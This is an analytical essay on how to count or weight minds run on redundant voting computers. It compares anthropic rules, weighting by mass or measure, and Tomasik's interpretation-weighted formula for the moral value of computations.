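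If the bet is in minutes of pleasure instead, each mind in the triple gains 20 minutes and the mind on the single machine loses 80. With three minds in the triple, the total gain is 60 minutes, less than the 80 lost, so buying is a mistake. With seven, the total gain is 140 minutes, so buying is a good idea. The break-even price now equals the credence for each count. But we can calculate that price only if we already know how many minds would enjoy the prize, so betting gives us no independent way to find the number.

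A commenter under mako yass's post makes a similar point with the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss determines whether Beauty wakes once or twice, with no memory of the other waking. If her bets pay once per experiment, she does best by acting as if the probability of waking only once were one half. If they pay once per waking, she does best with one third. The commenter doubts that there is a correct probability apart from the bets. mako yass replies that the two brains in the post are selfish and face different fates, so each needs to know which one it is.

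A mind might get evidence about the count by checking which machine it is on. mako yass imagines using a pair of mirrors to read the model number on the back of your own head. If you found that you were in the triple, this would favour seven minds over three by 7/8 to 3/4, or 7 to 6. If you found that you were on the single machine, it would favour one mind over seven by 4 to 1. This evidence is weak at best, and you couldn't share it, because whatever the true count is, the triple's body will report that it is the triple and the other body will report that it isn't.

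The evidence would be much stronger under the self-indication assumption. Tomasik's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* explains that this rule gives a higher probability to hypotheses with more observers, other things being equal. If the probability increases in proportion to the number of observers, then before you look in any mirror, the rule favors seven minds in the triple (eight in all, with the single machine) over one (two in all) by 4 to 1. With twenty machines instead of three, it would favor the subset count by 524,288 to 1.

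An engineer could then settle a philosophical dispute by switching on more machines. That result is wrong because both hypotheses describe the same machines in the same states, and your existence is not evidence for either way of counting the minds. The rule may be reasonable for choosing between a large universe and a small one, but it shouldn't apply to two ways of counting the minds in one universe.

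Tomasik doubts that "a set of observers" is well defined. In an ending he added in 2015, he recommends thinking of yourself as all of your copies at once. You then don't need a credence about which machine you are on, because you are choosing for all of them. But someone who cares about pleasure would still have to know whether the ticket brings 60 or 140 minutes of it.

### Mass, force, pattern and measure

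Giving each mind equal credence is only one possible rule. mako yass compares several, using a triplicate brain and an older brain with twice the combined mass of the three parts.

| What the credence depends on | Older brain : triplicate brain | Chance of being the older brain |
|---|---|---|
| Number of executions | 1 : 3 | 1/4 |
| Number of groups of executions | 1 : 7 | 1/8 |
| Mass | 2 : 1 | 2/3 |
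| Force | 1 : 1 | 1/2 |
| Pattern | 1 : 1 | 1/2 |

The figures come from the post, except for the row for groups, which this report adds. "Force" means power over the world, which is equal because each brain controls one body. mako yass rejects the force rule because a brain's power doesn't affect how likely you are to be that brain. The pattern rule treats identical computations as one. The objection to it is that if repetitions don't count, rare experiences are as probable as common ones, and we should expect to live very strange lives. This resembles Bostrom's argument about faulty thermometers.

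mako yass tentatively favours mass and energy as the basis for a mind's weight. This choice also matters for ethics, because the post uses the same weight to determine your credence and how much a mind's suffering or joy matters. On that view, building a paradise for minds with almost no weight would be a terrible waste.

Nora Belrose, a commenter, objects that counting requires sharp boundaries between minds, and that weighting by mass makes an efficient brain count for less than a wasteful one with the same experiences. Belrose suggested weighting by the information a system processes per second, which would give three identical machines three times the weight of one, but later abandoned the idea and came to doubt that "number of copies" has a definition that works in general. Another commenter compares the problem to a child who knows only that one of two cars will take him to town. He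 should think each car equally likely, even if one has three passenger seats and the other has one. The comparison is a fair warning against inventing evidence, but it assumes that there is only one child, and we don't know whether the extra executions in the voting system have minds of their own.

In *Weighting the probability of being a mind*, the forum user yttrium gives a separate argument for making the probability of being a mind proportional to the matter that computes it. One computer runs a mind that sees red and another runs a mind that sees green, so your chance of seeing red is 1/2. Somebody then splits the red computer lengthwise into two working computers and moves them apart. Once they are far apart, there seem to be two minds that see red and one that sees green, which makes the chance 2/3. But there seems to be no particular distance at which the chance should rise. If probability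 is proportional to matter, the two halves together have the same weight as the original computer, and the chance stays at 1/2.

Bostrom would reply that insulation makes the difference, not distance. Leaky insulation raises the same difficulty, though, so yttrium's problem doesn't disappear.

For the voting system, the rule gives 3/4 if each of the three machines is as heavy as the single one, and 1/2 if each is a third as heavy. The most reliable design that Lyons and Vanderkulk describe takes about six times the hardware of a single computer, so the rule gives 6/7 if the voting circuits count as part of what computes the mind.

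It is often unclear what counts as part of the system doing the computing. One reader asked yttrium about a one-kilogram rock on top of a one-kilogram computer, and about a hundred-kilogram computer that uses all but one kilogram to play solitaire. yttrium answered that the rock doesn't take part in the computation, and changed the proposal to say only that the probability grows with the size of the system that does the computing. Another reader pointed out that slow computers should then also count for more, since they take longer to compute the same thoughts.

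Even if we knew which matter to include, thicker wires would make a mind more probable and its toothache worse, though the mind could never notice the difference. In *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, Tomasik proposed a criterion that rules this out: if you couldn't tell from the inside which of two versions of your brain you were, the two deserve equal weight. He also recognized that asking which one "you" are already assumes how many of you there are, so the criterion can't determine whether the triple is one version or three.

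*Is Brain Size Morally Relevant*, an essay on Tomasik's website Reducing Suffering, makes weighting by size more attractive by comparing a divided computer to a large painting cut into four pieces. It would be odd if cutting the painting made it four times as valuable. But each slice of the computer runs the whole program, whereas a quarter of the painting doesn't show the whole picture.

The same essay quotes Paul Almond, who concluded from an example like Bostrom's that a mind on a more redundant substrate has more value. Almond explains this with a quantity he calls measure, which depends on how many ways there are to find a mind in a physical system. We can ignore A and still find the mind in B or C, so three machines offer more ways to find it than one. He prefers to think of measure as a density rather than a number of minds.

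It is unclear how to count the ways to find the mind in the machines. If each group of machines (A, B, C, AB, AC, BC and ABC) is a different way, the triple has seven times the measure of a single machine. If the measure is instead the proportion of groups that contain the mind, it is seven out of seven for the triple and one out of one for the single machine, so the redundancy does not increase it.

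Almond also allows very elaborate interpretations, and suggests that we could find any algorithm in a single electron. A commenter on *Taking Occam Seriously*, a LessWrong post, objects to a similar claim about the molecules in a wall. The commenter argues that anyone who reads a program into the molecules' random motion has to do the computing themselves, whereas a real computer's screen and keyboard don't have to become more complex as the program runs. This is a good reason to give the wall very little measure, but it doesn't apply to the composites, because AB's states are almost as easy to read as A's.

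### Replacing the count with a weight

Tomasik offers the most developed alternative to counting. He thinks physics contains no separate fact about which systems are conscious. Instead, we attribute minds to some systems and not others, and how much we attribute depends partly on our values. If he is right, the example of the doctor choosing between the machines and the million people is a legitimate reason to reject the subset count, because our moral judgements help determine the answer. The example is much weaker evidence if the number of minds is a fact independent of us, since facts can have consequences we dislike.

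An essay on Reducing Suffering turns this view into a formula. Let p be a physical system and i a way of interpreting it, so that c(p, i) is the computation that p performs on that interpretation. If V is the moral value of a computation and w is the weight of an interpretation, then

value of p = Σᵢ w(p, i) × V(c(p, i)),

where the weights for any one system add up to 1. Simpler interpretations get more weight. One option is to make the weight proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that translates the physical states into the states of the computation. An interpretation that needs ten more bits then gets 1/1,024 of the weight.

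An interpretation also gets more weight if the system would have followed the program on other inputs. Tomasik's essay on Reducing Suffering treats this as a matter of degree because of an example in which a conscious program runs on one input and a programmer deletes all the branches that input never uses. If consciousness strictly required the unused branches, the shorter program would be less conscious, even though it does almost the same work.

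Degrees are useful for gradual cases. As votes become more frequent, a changed memory in A lasts less time before the other two overrule it, so the interpretation of A as an independent run can gradually lose weight.

A drawback is that the simplest interpretations don't describe minds. Any process with a "before" and an "after" can be interpreted as running a two-state program, and that interpretation will get far more weight than interpreting the process as a person with a toothache. Tomasik suggests that such programs may have too little value to matter, but he also considers the possibility that they matter more in total than people do.

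We still need a count to use the formula. Suppose we apply it to an hour of toothache, treating ABC as one system and considering only two interpretations, each with a weight of ½. On the first, ABC runs a single program with error correction, and on the second, it runs three copies of a program. The total is ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2 hours if three copies are three times as bad as one, but 1 hour if they are no worse than one.

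We could apply the formula to A, B and C separately instead. The weights add up to 1 for each machine, so the total is three hours. If we also include the pairs and the whole, the total is seven hours. Making the weights add up to 1 stops a single system from gaining extra minds whenever somebody thinks of a new interpretation, but it doesn't tell us which systems to include. Applying the formula once, to the whole universe, would only move the problem into V, which would have to determine how much worse a universe is when it contains three identical toothaches. Tomasik would like a function that values the universe without dividing it up, but suspects that no welfare-based ethics can have one.

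Commenters under both forum posts suggest weighting each mind by how many binary digits it takes to point to it, with each extra digit halving the weight. One notes that picking out either half of a split computer takes one more digit than picking out the whole, so the halves together keep the original weight. Another asks whether this depends on the language we use.

Choosing a language amounts to choosing a count, because the chance of being in the triple depends on which things have names of equal length. If our language has one-digit names for "the single machine" and "the triple", the chance is 1/2. If it has two-digit names for the four machines, each has a weight of 1/4, and the chance is 3/4. If it has three-digit names for the single machine and the seven groups, each has a weight of 1/8, and the chance is 7/8.

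Mass works better in this respect. If we count each gram of computing matter once, A, B and C have a total weight of three units, and the composites add nothing because they are made of the same grams. This works only if mass replaces the count entirely. If we kept all seven groups and weighted each by its mass, the total would be 3 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 3 = 12 units, and the chance of being in the triple would be 12/13.

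We can total any quantity that adds up in this way without counting minds. We could use energy or the number of operations instead of mass, but then a toothache would get worse if the computer wasted power or ran an inefficient program.
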